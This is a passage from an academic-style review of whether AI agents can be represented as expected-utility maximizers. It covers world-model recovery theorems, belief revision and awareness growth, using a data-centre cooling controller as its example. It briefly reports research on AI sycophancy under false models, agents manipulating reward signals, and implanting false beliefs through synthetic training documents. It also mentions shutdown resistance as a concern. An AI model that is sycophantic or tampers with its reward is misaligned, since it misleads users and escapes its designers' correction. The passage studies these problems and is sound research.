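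Richens and colleagues partly anticipate this. They state the theorem for agents that can achieve every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only a small subset of those goals, and they expect that other sets of tasks would also work. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a simpler set in which the agent chooses between seeing an outcome r times in a row and missing it s times in a row. With this set, the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer. These tasks still test what the agent expects and aren't work it would do for a customer.

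A fixed failure rate is also harder to maintain on longer goals. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance on each of 100 independent sub-goals has only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the best possible chance on the whole sequence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind: for any suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal, and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which the policy does worse than that rate. The paper proposes certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. Its main algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, though, so it is better suited to checking an agent against a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

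Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of several training lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then applied a simplified version of the algorithm and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth setting of the test goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
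|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models were fairly accurate anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. But these model-based agents estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model that researchers built into an agent, but it isn't evidence that an agent without such a component would acquire one.

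### Why myopic agents reveal no model

Now suppose every goal has to be reached at the next step. An optimal agent picks whichever action gives the best chance of landing in the goal states. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices place no limits on any single transition probability. An observer can't rule out that all the actions have the same effects, in which case every choice is optimal and the probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1.

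The choices do reveal comparisons between probabilities. If the controller runs the fan when its goal is a normal hall in one minute, then running it must be at least as likely to achieve that goal as leaving it off. But the choice is the same whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01.

Savage's agent could measure its probabilities against coin flips. In the longer goals, probabilities can be measured against the count of successes out of 50 instead. A myopic agent has neither the coin flips nor the count.

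### Average performance, chance and hidden states

Nayebi replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret over the test goals, and allows the agent to randomize its choices. Regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. Suppose one alternative succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the agent picks the better one 85% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.675, so its regret is 0.1. If it picked the worse alternative more than 15% of the time, its regret would exceed 0.1. Nayebi shows that low average regret limits such mistakes across the set of goals, and that one can then estimate the transition probabilities from how often the agent picks each alternative.

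Cifuentes keeps the limit on the worst failure and finds that random choice matters. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action and then does its best succeeds at either-or goals like the one above with probability 1/2. This is at least half the best achievable rate in any environment, so the agent has a failure rate of at most 0.5 without any information about the fan. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate would reveal the probability to within 0.10. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 1/2 for agents that may choose at random.

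Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds even if the agent sees nothing, as long as its goals refer to the true states. After its first action, an agent with no time limit can wander at random until it has made all 50 tries, so it needs to know about the environment only to choose which alternative to pursue. It might achieve its goal without knowing it. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead, the theorem fails, because an agent that always sees the same thing doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

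Nayebi's approach is closer to the situation of a real system. Each test specifies a series of actions and a possible series of observations, and the agent bets on whether the observations will follow the actions. These bets show only whether each probability is above or below 1/2. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but an optimal agent makes the same bets. Measuring a probability requires letting the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15.

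These bets also show what an agent must remember. Suppose the thermometer reads "warm" in two situations, but in one the fan has just started and in the other it has been running for an hour. The probability that the hall will be normal in ten minutes is 0.75 in the first situation and 0.25 in the second. A controller that treats them alike must have an average regret of at least 1/3 over the two bets, so one with lower regret must keep some record of the fan. It needn't remember anything the bets don't test. Nayebi stresses that these conclusions depend on the tasks, and that different tasks select for different internal structures.

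### What a single goal or reward reveals

Many systems train on one reward rather than thousands of either-or goals. Harwood and colleagues ask how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals about its environment. They assume that the reward is a non-constant function of the state and that all environments with n states and m actions are equally probable beforehand. Under these assumptions, the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. For an environment the size of the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the transitions requires 1,900 independent numbers. Optimality at one task thus requires some information about the world, but very little compared with a complete model.

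In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) finds that many different sets of transition probabilities can fit the optimal actions, even when we know those actions for every possible reward that depends on the current state and action. In an environment of the same size, these sets typically form a family with 380 dimensions, one fifth of the original 1,900. Two models in this family agree, for every such reward, on how much better one action is than another, but they predict different next states. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the optimal actions usually determine the model. We can therefore infer the most about an agent's world from its competence when its tasks reward particular results of particular actions.

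### What the recovered model leaves out

Even a perfect table of transition probabilities lacks some of the information in a structural causal model. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, at the same moment. Almost any transition probabilities are compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. In the data centre, the table might show that a warm hall and a ringing alarm always occur together. If none of the controller's actions can silence the alarm, the table doesn't show whether silencing it would cool the hall. The 2024 theorem recovers relations of this kind because its agent must adapt to interventions on the variables themselves. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

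The recovered model also lacks counterfactuals. Suppose that the fan and a vent would each cool the hall with probability 1/2, and that the controller tried the fan and it failed. The vent would have failed too if the same hidden fault stops both, but it would have worked if it works exactly when the fan doesn't. The two cases have the same transition probabilities, so an agent can be optimal in both without distinguishing them. Nayebi shows that determining whether the vent would have worked requires further assumptions about the hidden factors.

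As in Savage's theorem, the theorist chooses the states, and a trained network may not divide the world in the same way. The 2025 theorem assumes finitely many states, and the observer expresses every goal in terms of them. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't require the agent to notice that a contractor has rewired the fan.

### Goals as an input

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but the probabilities may be wildly wrong. Richens and colleagues remark that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. Their own selection theorem derives approximately true probabilities but no utilities, because the observer supplies the goals.

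They compare their algorithm with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model. Their algorithm derives a model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knows neither the model nor the goal can't simply run the last two methods in turn, because each requires the other's output as an input.

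Selection theorems can therefore support the premise about causal world models but not the premise about goals. An agent that does well on every goal it receives must have information about how its actions affect the world, but it may have no lasting goal of its own, or one that these tests never reveal. The proofs give no reason to expect a goal that would lead it to gather resources or resist shutdown.

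### Encoding a model and using one

The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues mean any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, and they prove that an observer can compute one from the agent's policy. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses it.

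The stored table that can fit an as-if description would also pass this test. If the controller looked up its first action for each either-or goal in that table, the algorithm would still return 0.29. In this sense the policy encodes the model, even though nothing in the controller calculates with that number.

Such a table would be impossibly large for a general agent, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A trained network has to compress its answers, and storing the transition probabilities along with a planning method would be an efficient way to do so. This argument makes it plausible that very general agents use a model, but it isn't part of any of the proofs. A network might instead rely on many separate rules of thumb that happen to agree with a single model on the goals researchers test.

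*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) shows experimentally how much usable information a system can encode without an explicit model. The agents in the experiments learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. A Q-value should equal the expected reward at the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The method searches for transition probabilities that make this true for all of an agent's goals at once. With one goal, there may be many solutions. In a maze, for example, the Q-values show whether a step leads closer to the exit, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to. With a varied enough set of goals, only one solution remains.

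One of their agents controlled a simulated robot arm and had trained on only four goals, all about the arm's position. The researchers extracted a model from its Q-values and trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at making the arm reach particular speeds, which the original agent had never trained to do. So the Q-values contained accurate information about how the arm moves. But the researchers, not the agent, extracted this information and used it for the new goals, and they describe an extracted model only as one possible account of what the agent believes.

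To find out whether a network uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers find a pattern of activity that seems to represent some part of the world, such as the position of pieces in a board game, then alter it and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. The result matters to anyone who wants to correct a system's beliefs. Even if an engineer derives 0.29 from the controller's choices and knows that the fan has since weakened, the network may have no place where the engineer can change that number.

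## Agents that revise their causal beliefs

Halpern and Piermont's axioms, like Savage's, concern an agent's preferences at one moment, but a learning system revises its beliefs about causes over time, even when its list of variables stays the same. If it considered several causal models from the start and the evidence only shifts its confidence among them, one probability distribution and one utility function can describe it throughout. That description can fail if the evidence fits none of those models.

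### Updating among known models

Suppose the cooling controller expects three mild days and again assigns probability 0.6 to the fan cooling the hall and 0.4 to the air vent cooling it. Its daily utilities are still 1 for a normal hall and 0.75 for a warm one, less 0.1 if the fan runs. For a single day, running the fan has an expected utility of 0.9, and leaving it off has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. But the controller can also rank policies for all three days.

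| Policy | If the fan cools the hall | If the vent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan on every day | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Fan off every day | 2.25 | 3 | 2.55 |
| Fan off on day 1, then on only if the hall became warm | 2.55 | 3 | 2.73 |

The best policy begins with the act that is worse over one day, because the result shows what cools the hall. If the hall stays normal, the controller will prefer to leave the fan off from then on, which reverses its one-day ranking. But its ranking of policies hasn't changed, and it is still carrying out the policy it ranked highest at the start, with the same prior (its initial probabilities) and the same utilities.

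Halpern and colleagues describe such agents in general. Each day's context is drawn at random from a distribution the agent knows. The agent intervenes, observes some of the variables, and updates its probabilities for the causal models by Bayes' rule. The value of an action is its expected utility today plus a discount factor δ times the value of choosing well from tomorrow on, with updated beliefs. An observer who ignores the second term will misjudge the controller's beliefs. Seeing the fan left off, the observer would infer that the controller assigns a probability below 0.4 to the fan cooling the hall, when the controller's probability is 0.6.

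An agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever it prefers in advance to do f rather than g if a certain signal arrives, it still prefers f once the signal arrives. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) proves a version of the well-known result that an expected utility maximizer is dynamically consistent if and only if all its later beliefs follow from one prior by Bayes' rule. The proof assumes that the agent gives every combination of state and signal a positive probability.

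### Evidence that no model can explain

Now suppose that the hall overheats on a mild day with the fan running. Both of the controller's models predicted a normal hall, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. For such cases Halpern and colleagues use a conditional probability system, which has a separate distribution μ_F for every non-empty set F of models. It obeys two rules:

- μ_F(F) = 1. Given that the true model is in F, the agent is certain that it is.
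- If F″ is part of F′ and F′ is part of F, then μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′).

After an observation, the agent discards every model that couldn't have produced it, takes the distribution for the set that remains, and updates that distribution by Bayes' rule.

The second rule is the usual definition of conditional probability as long as F′ has positive probability. Suppose two models could explain the overheated hall. In one, the fan draws in hot air. In the other, the hall overheats whenever the weather isn't cold, whatever the fan does. The controller gave the pair probability zero, so the rule only requires that 0 = μ_F′(F″) × 0. The controller may now give the hot-air model a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Its old beliefs don't determine which, and neither do its old preferences, because it was indifferent between policies that differed only after an event it thought impossible. So a prior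 and a utility function can rank every policy without predicting what the controller will do after such a surprise. Halpern and colleagues treat the extra distributions as an analyst's model of the agent's later behaviour, which the agent needn't anticipate.

Their example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. Local people breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the resulting utility is −5. None of his models included this possibility, so he adopts one that does and withdraws the bounty.

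Some rules for revision conflict with the agent's earlier plans. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) discusses a model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva in which the agent may replace its prior after any event with a probability at or below a threshold ε. Suppose ε is 2%, and the controller gives a 1% chance to a brief, harmless spike in temperature, which it plans to ignore. When the spike comes, the controller abandons its prior, becomes convinced that the fan has failed, and shuts the servers down. Because the spike had positive probability, no single prior and utility function can produce both the plan and the shutdown.

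### False beliefs that last

Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as a combination of beliefs and an action, where the action is optimal given the beliefs and its results never change them. They imagine a tribe, the Aitions, who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they are certain that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The Aitions expect a utility of 9 a day from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it, as if a sunrise were worth 10 and the effort of the ritual subtracted 1. The sun rises every morning, as they predicted, so they never find out that skipping the ritual would give them 10.

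A little doubt may not help. Suppose the Aitions give probability p to the truth, and think that if they skip the ritual and are wrong, they will lose one sunrise and can then resume. The test is worthwhile only if

p × 10/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × 9δ/(1 − δ) > 9/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to p > 9(1 − δ)/(10 − 9δ). With δ = 0.9 they need a p of more than 47%, and with δ = 0.99 more than 8%. A tribe with δ = 0.99 and a p of 5% will perform the ritual forever. Its doubts will stay at 5%, because both models predict a sunrise after the ritual.

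Halpern and colleagues prove that behaviour always reaches a steady state if the context never varies and the conditional probability system covers the true model. This is because every change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. But the beliefs in that steady state may be false.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021) studies which false models survive competition from rival models. The agent acts on one model until a rival explains the data better by a set factor. Some false models can persist even when the rival is true, because the actions they recommend produce exactly the data they predict. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so never see evidence against their pessimism, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn. A controller that believes its fan draws in hot air likewise keeps the fan off, and its predictions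 about the hall are then correct.

Rewards may not correct behaviour that rests on a false model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI agent that can answer honestly or sycophantically, using an equilibrium concept from Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In such an equilibrium, the agent believes whichever of its models best fit the data that its own actions generate. If the agent's model is correct, honesty is the only stable behaviour whenever it is more likely to succeed than sycophancy. With the false model in the analysis, honesty is guaranteed only if its probability of success is above one half and sycophancy's is below one half. If those probabilities are 0.8 for honesty and 0.6 for sycophancy, honesty is guaranteed for an agent with the correct model but not for one with the false model.

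### Choices that never settle

When the context varies, behaviour may never settle. Halpern and colleagues give an example with two actions, r and l, which could stand for running the right or left of two fans. The controller considers two models. In one, r keeps the hall normal with probability 0.75 and l with probability 0.5, and in the other the probabilities are reversed. In fact each fan keeps the hall normal with probability 0.5, a possibility the controller has never considered.

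If the controller kept choosing r, it would see a normal hall on half the days. The model favouring l predicts this rate for r, so the controller would become confident in that model and switch to l. The same process would then lead it back to r. The table shows a controller that maximizes each day's chance of a normal hall when the results happen to alternate.

| Day | Probability of the model favouring r | Expected success of r | Expected success of l | Choice | Hall |
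|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.61 | r | normal |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 | r | warm |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.63 | l | normal |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.66 | l | warm |

On day 5 the probability is 0.55 again and the cycle restarts. Random results would make the switching irregular, but it would never stop.

The controller always expects its chosen fan to succeed at least 62.5% of the time, but the fan succeeds only 50% of the time. Neither model rules out any day's result, so the controller never has to abandon them. Esponda and Pouzo's agents are in the same position. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes, only the outside analyst considers that the agents' models might be wrong.

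### What a pooled record shows

The controller maximized expected utility on each of the four days, and its choices follow from one prior over its two models, updated by Bayes' rule. An observer who pools the days may still conclude that it isn't maximizing anything, because it chose r over l twice and l over r twice, and no fixed ranking of the two acts can make all four choices strict preferences. This observer would be combining rankings that the controller made with different evidence. A representation at a time covers the controller's ranking of acts on one day, while a representation over time covers its ranking of policies.

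It is too easy to represent a record of choices over time as expected utility maximization. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, proves that any sequence of actions is optimal for some combination of beliefs and utilities if the observer knows neither. Suppose someone sometimes carries an umbrella. Let their utility be 1 for having it when it rains or leaving it at home when it's sunny, and 0 otherwise. Then assume they gave rain a probability of 3/4 on each day they took it and 1/4 on each day they didn't. These beliefs make every choice optimal, even if they have no connection with the weather.

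An observer who knows the utilities can rule out some records. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives the example of a firm choosing between two technologies, worth 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. Waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor below 1. If that factor is less than 0.8, no information could justify waiting, because waiting yields less than 4 at best and choosing by coin toss now yields 4 on average. Other odd behaviour passes the paper's test, such as a company investing in a project and then abandoning it. The company loses money in every state of the world, but it may have had good news followed by bad. The paper's theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect its information, whereas the controller's evidence depends on which fan it runs.

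Engineers can learn more about an agent by controlling the evidence it receives. Suppose a sensor reports "hot" with probability 0.9 in hot weather and 0.1 otherwise. After a "hot" report, a controller that started at even odds should assign hot weather a probability of 0.9, but it assigns only 0.7. Noor and Yang show that such an agent may still be following Bayes' rule without fully trusting its source. Here the controller may think there is a 50% chance that the sensor is reporting at random. An engineer can test this by making "hot" reports ten times rarer in both kinds of weather. After such a report, a controller with complete trust would still reach 0.9, while the distrustful one would reach only about 0.54.

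### A prior over every possible model

A defender of the utility-maximizer picture can reply that we should give the agent a prior over every possible causal model. The agent could then explain any evidence, and one prior and one utility function would permanently rank its policies. Halpern and colleagues include this as a special case, in which the agent does not need a conditional probability system.

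The agent would need a prior over a very large number of causal models. Even if we fix the causal order as fan, temperature, alarm, the data centre's four variables allow 8 × 729 × 262,144 models, or about 1.5 billion. With ten two-valued variables, the last one alone has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible equations. A system might store this prior compactly, but it would also have to make the kind of all-embracing plan that Savage thought ridiculous. Halpern and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people instead hold a single causal hypothesis and adjust it in small steps.

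The reply also requires the observer to know the prior, which is demanding. Suppose the controller with two fans had initially given a 1% probability to the fans being equally good, which is in fact true. By the end of day 64 it would think this more likely than not. Yet it would make the same choices as before, because equally good fans give it no reason to prefer either one. Its behaviour would differ only if it had a third option, such as chilled water that keeps the hall normal 55% of the time. The original controller would never buy the water, since it always expects one of the fans to have at least a 62.5% chance of keeping the hall normal. The controller with the 1% prior would switch to water on day 73. The reply can therefore yield predictions, but only once someone has specified the prior and the utilities.

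The broadest version of the idea is AIXI, a theoretical agent with a prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that no program can compute AIXI's choices and show that those choices depend strongly on the prior. Their "dogmatic prior" gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The agent never tests this belief while it follows the policy, so the belief doesn't weaken. The Aitions would be in the same position if they thought that skipping one ritual would end all sunrises. They would then need a p above 90% to risk skipping it, however patient they were. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, for every policy there is a prior this broad under which only that policy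 is optimal, so the breadth of the prior doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Extra exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that model were true. But such an agent will sometimes choose an action that, by its own beliefs, has lower expected utility than another available action. It therefore no longer fits the description of an expected utility maximizer, which the prior was meant to preserve.

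### Context, memory and further training

For a language model with fixed weights, new text in the context is the closest thing to evidence for updating among known models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models learning from examples in the context as Bayesian updating over latent concepts, and predicts that behaviour will change along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. In this theory, steering a model by adding a vector to its internal activations changes its prior, so an engineer who does this is altering the agent rather than giving it evidence.

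The same evidence moves some models more than others. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence moved Qwen3 towards the truth by 4.37 decibans on average and Claude Opus 5 by 1.39. (Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten.) These shifts would raise a probability of 50% to 73% and 58%, respectively. Both models could still be following Bayes' rule while assigning different strengths to the evidence.

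Larger shifts are harder to interpret. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases and its choices of action in 40.6%, compared with 24.9% and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A changed answer to a moral question might reflect new values or deference rather than a new belief about the world.

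A memory that carries notes between sessions extends the context, so it adds nothing new in principle as long as the notes are complete. But if the software deletes the note that the vent cools the hall, the controller will go back to running the fan. A Bayesian agent never loses evidence this way, and an observer who pools the sessions would see a reversal that no new evidence explains.

Further training replaces one policy with another, and the new policy need not be what the old one would have prescribed given the training data as evidence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. The model applied many such claims in related tasks and defended them in debate, but it often abandoned claims that it had only read in a prompt when challenged.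 A model taught a blatant falsehood, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. It is hard to assign that model a single belief about gravity even at one moment.

Training also determines how much weight a model gives to its context, and can change whether the model treats a sentence in its prompt as a claim or as background knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about ten thousand false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. When the tag stated a fact the model had not seen before, the model acted on it without citing the tag 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% before training. However, it abandoned the facts under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact did.

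## Agents that acquire new variables and concepts

An agent's ontology is the set of variables and concepts it uses to describe the world. So far the cooling controller has revised its beliefs but kept the same variables. A learning system may also begin to consider a possibility, variable or concept that its earlier model lacked. Decision theorists call this awareness growth. For example, the controller might at first model the server hall with a single temperature, then discover that the front and rear can differ.

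Before this discovery, the controller is unaware of the rear of the hall rather than uncertain about it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) distinguishes the two. An uncertain agent can conceive of something but doesn't know whether it is true, while an unaware agent has no conception of it. Unawareness also differs from assigning probability zero. A controller that thinks the hall can't overheat on a mild day is certain that it won't, whereas a controller without the concept of zones assigns no probability to "the rear is hotter than the front" or to its negation. Conditional probability systems don't help, because they cover only surprises that the agent could already describe.

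### A new domain for preferences

The axioms of Savage, of Bolker, and of Halpern and Piermont all constrain an agent's preferences over one fixed domain. Adding a variable creates a new domain with its own preference relation. If the controller replaces the temperature of the hall with two zone temperatures, each with three values, the number of plans it must rank rises from about 10⁵⁶ to about 10²³³. The axioms apply to each ranking separately and don't relate one to the other, so a controller could satisfy every axiom before and after the change and have two unrelated utility functions.

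Savage treated the consequences in a small world as acts in a larger one, but this connects the two worlds only for someone who already has the larger one.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, add axioms that link an agent's preferences before and after its awareness grows. They start from finite sets of acts and consequences, and define a state as a list of the consequence of each act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

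Suppose the controller can run the fan or keep it off, and considers three states possible. It then discovers that running the fan in humid weather can leave the servers wet, a consequence it had never considered.

| State | Fan on | Fan off | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | normal | normal | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Mild | normal | warm | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Hot | warm | overheated | 0.2 | 0.18 |
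| Humid | wet | warm | none | 0.1 |

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility at each level of awareness. For the discovery of new consequences, two further axioms connect the levels:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as it did before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same consequences in every new state, the agent ranks them by their consequences in the old states, in the same order as before.

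The ratios between the probabilities of the old states therefore don't change. In the table they are 5 : 3 : 2 both before and after. Bayes' rule moves probability from states that the evidence excludes to the remaining states, in proportion to their existing probabilities. Here probability moves the other way, from the old states to the new one, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". When the agent discovers a new act, the old states split but still cover every possibility, so they keep the probabilities they had. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow a discovery to rule out some old states, and then the ratios stay the same only among those still possible.

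The theorem doesn't determine how probable the new state should be, so the 0.1 is an extra assumption. Karni and Vierø think this gap is no worse than the one in Savage's theory, which doesn't specify which prior an agent should start with.

The new utility function extends the old one. The three temperatures can keep their utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0, but the axioms allow any utility w for wet servers. Running the fan now has an expected utility of 0.855 + 0.1w, compared with 0.7275 for keeping it off, so the controller will run the fan only if w is above −1.275. An observer who knew all its old utilities and all its new probabilities, but not w, couldn't predict its choice between these two familiar acts.

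Cases where an old consequence splits into several are harder still. In *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2018) derives similar rules for a framework like Savage's, but the rule for utilities covers only outcomes that the change in awareness leaves unaffected. It therefore doesn't cover a "warm hall" that turns out to be several different outcomes.

### Evidence in new terms

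An agent often learns a new distinction and some evidence about it at the same time. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) describes a patient who thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests exclude C2. Bayes' rule doesn't apply because he hadn't assigned a probability to C2.

Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides the probability of C between its variants, leaving the old probabilities unchanged, and then applies Bayes' rule. If he divides it equally, he gets 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. Other divisions are just as acceptable, so the probability of A can end up anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3, but A must remain twice as probable as B.

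The rule barely constrains an agent that discovers a new dimension. Suppose the controller learns that the hall has two zones and that the rear is hotter than the front today. This evidence is compatible with any weather, and the controller's old beliefs don't determine how strongly it favors one kind over another. Its probability for hot weather may therefore move from 0.2 to anything between 0 and 1. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and considers this flexibility appropriate. The theory also assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same over time, so it does not cover changes in the controller's goals.

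### When the ratios should change

Several philosophers deny that rational agents must keep the old ratios even in simpler cases. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. It now seems reasonable to consider an affair less likely, relative to an ordinary warm friendship, than you did before, although you had considered both from the start.

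In that example the list of explanations expands. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios can also change when an agent only refines its old possibilities. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realize that its language could be easy or difficult. Because you expect the cinema's simple-minded owner to choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy.

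A defender could reply that your awareness first grows without changing any probability ratios, and you then learn something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since no new evidence arrives. This seems right for the film, where the new concept itself lets you infer something from what you already knew. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between two propositions' probabilities should stay the same only if the new possibilities are irrelevant as evidence for one over the other.

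That restriction may not be enough. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, describes a flat in which you know of two residents, a landlord and a tenant called Bob. You hear singing in the shower and give each a probability of 1/2 of being the singer. Then you realize there could be another tenant. It seems natural to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord equally, perhaps to 1/3 each. In a second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 1/2, and only the probability of the lion should fall.

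The two cases have the same logical form, with the landlord in the place of heads and Bob in the place of the lion. A rule based only on this form can't give the right answer in both. You also need to know that the chance of heads doesn't depend on the engraving, but the chance that the landlord is singing depends on how many people live in the flat. In reply to Mahtani, *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) proposes separating how an agent revises its awareness from how it extends its beliefs, and argues that we need a theory of awareness revision before we can state a rule for belief extension. Utilities raise the same difficulty, because an agent has to relate its old concepts to its new ones before it can carry its goals over.

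### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. When the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might tell an agent to maintain a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its utility function no longer refers to anything in its model.

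An agent that cared only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, could avoid the crisis, because those inputs don't change when its model does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers want certain changes in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the reward signal, which is only a proxy for those changes.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the utility function from the agent's old model to its new one. Each model has finitely many hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to every new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states under that distribution.

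To find φ, the method also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the aim is that

ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x, with A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

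A program starts from random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the program produced this map:

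| Cell in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

The fifth cell gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But suppose its original goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left. The same map would give the new third cell a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth cell 1. If the designers cared about the distance from the left end, the agent would go one cell too far. The map preserves the structure of the agent's predictions, but that structure doesn't show why anyone wanted the agent to stand in a particular place.

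De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

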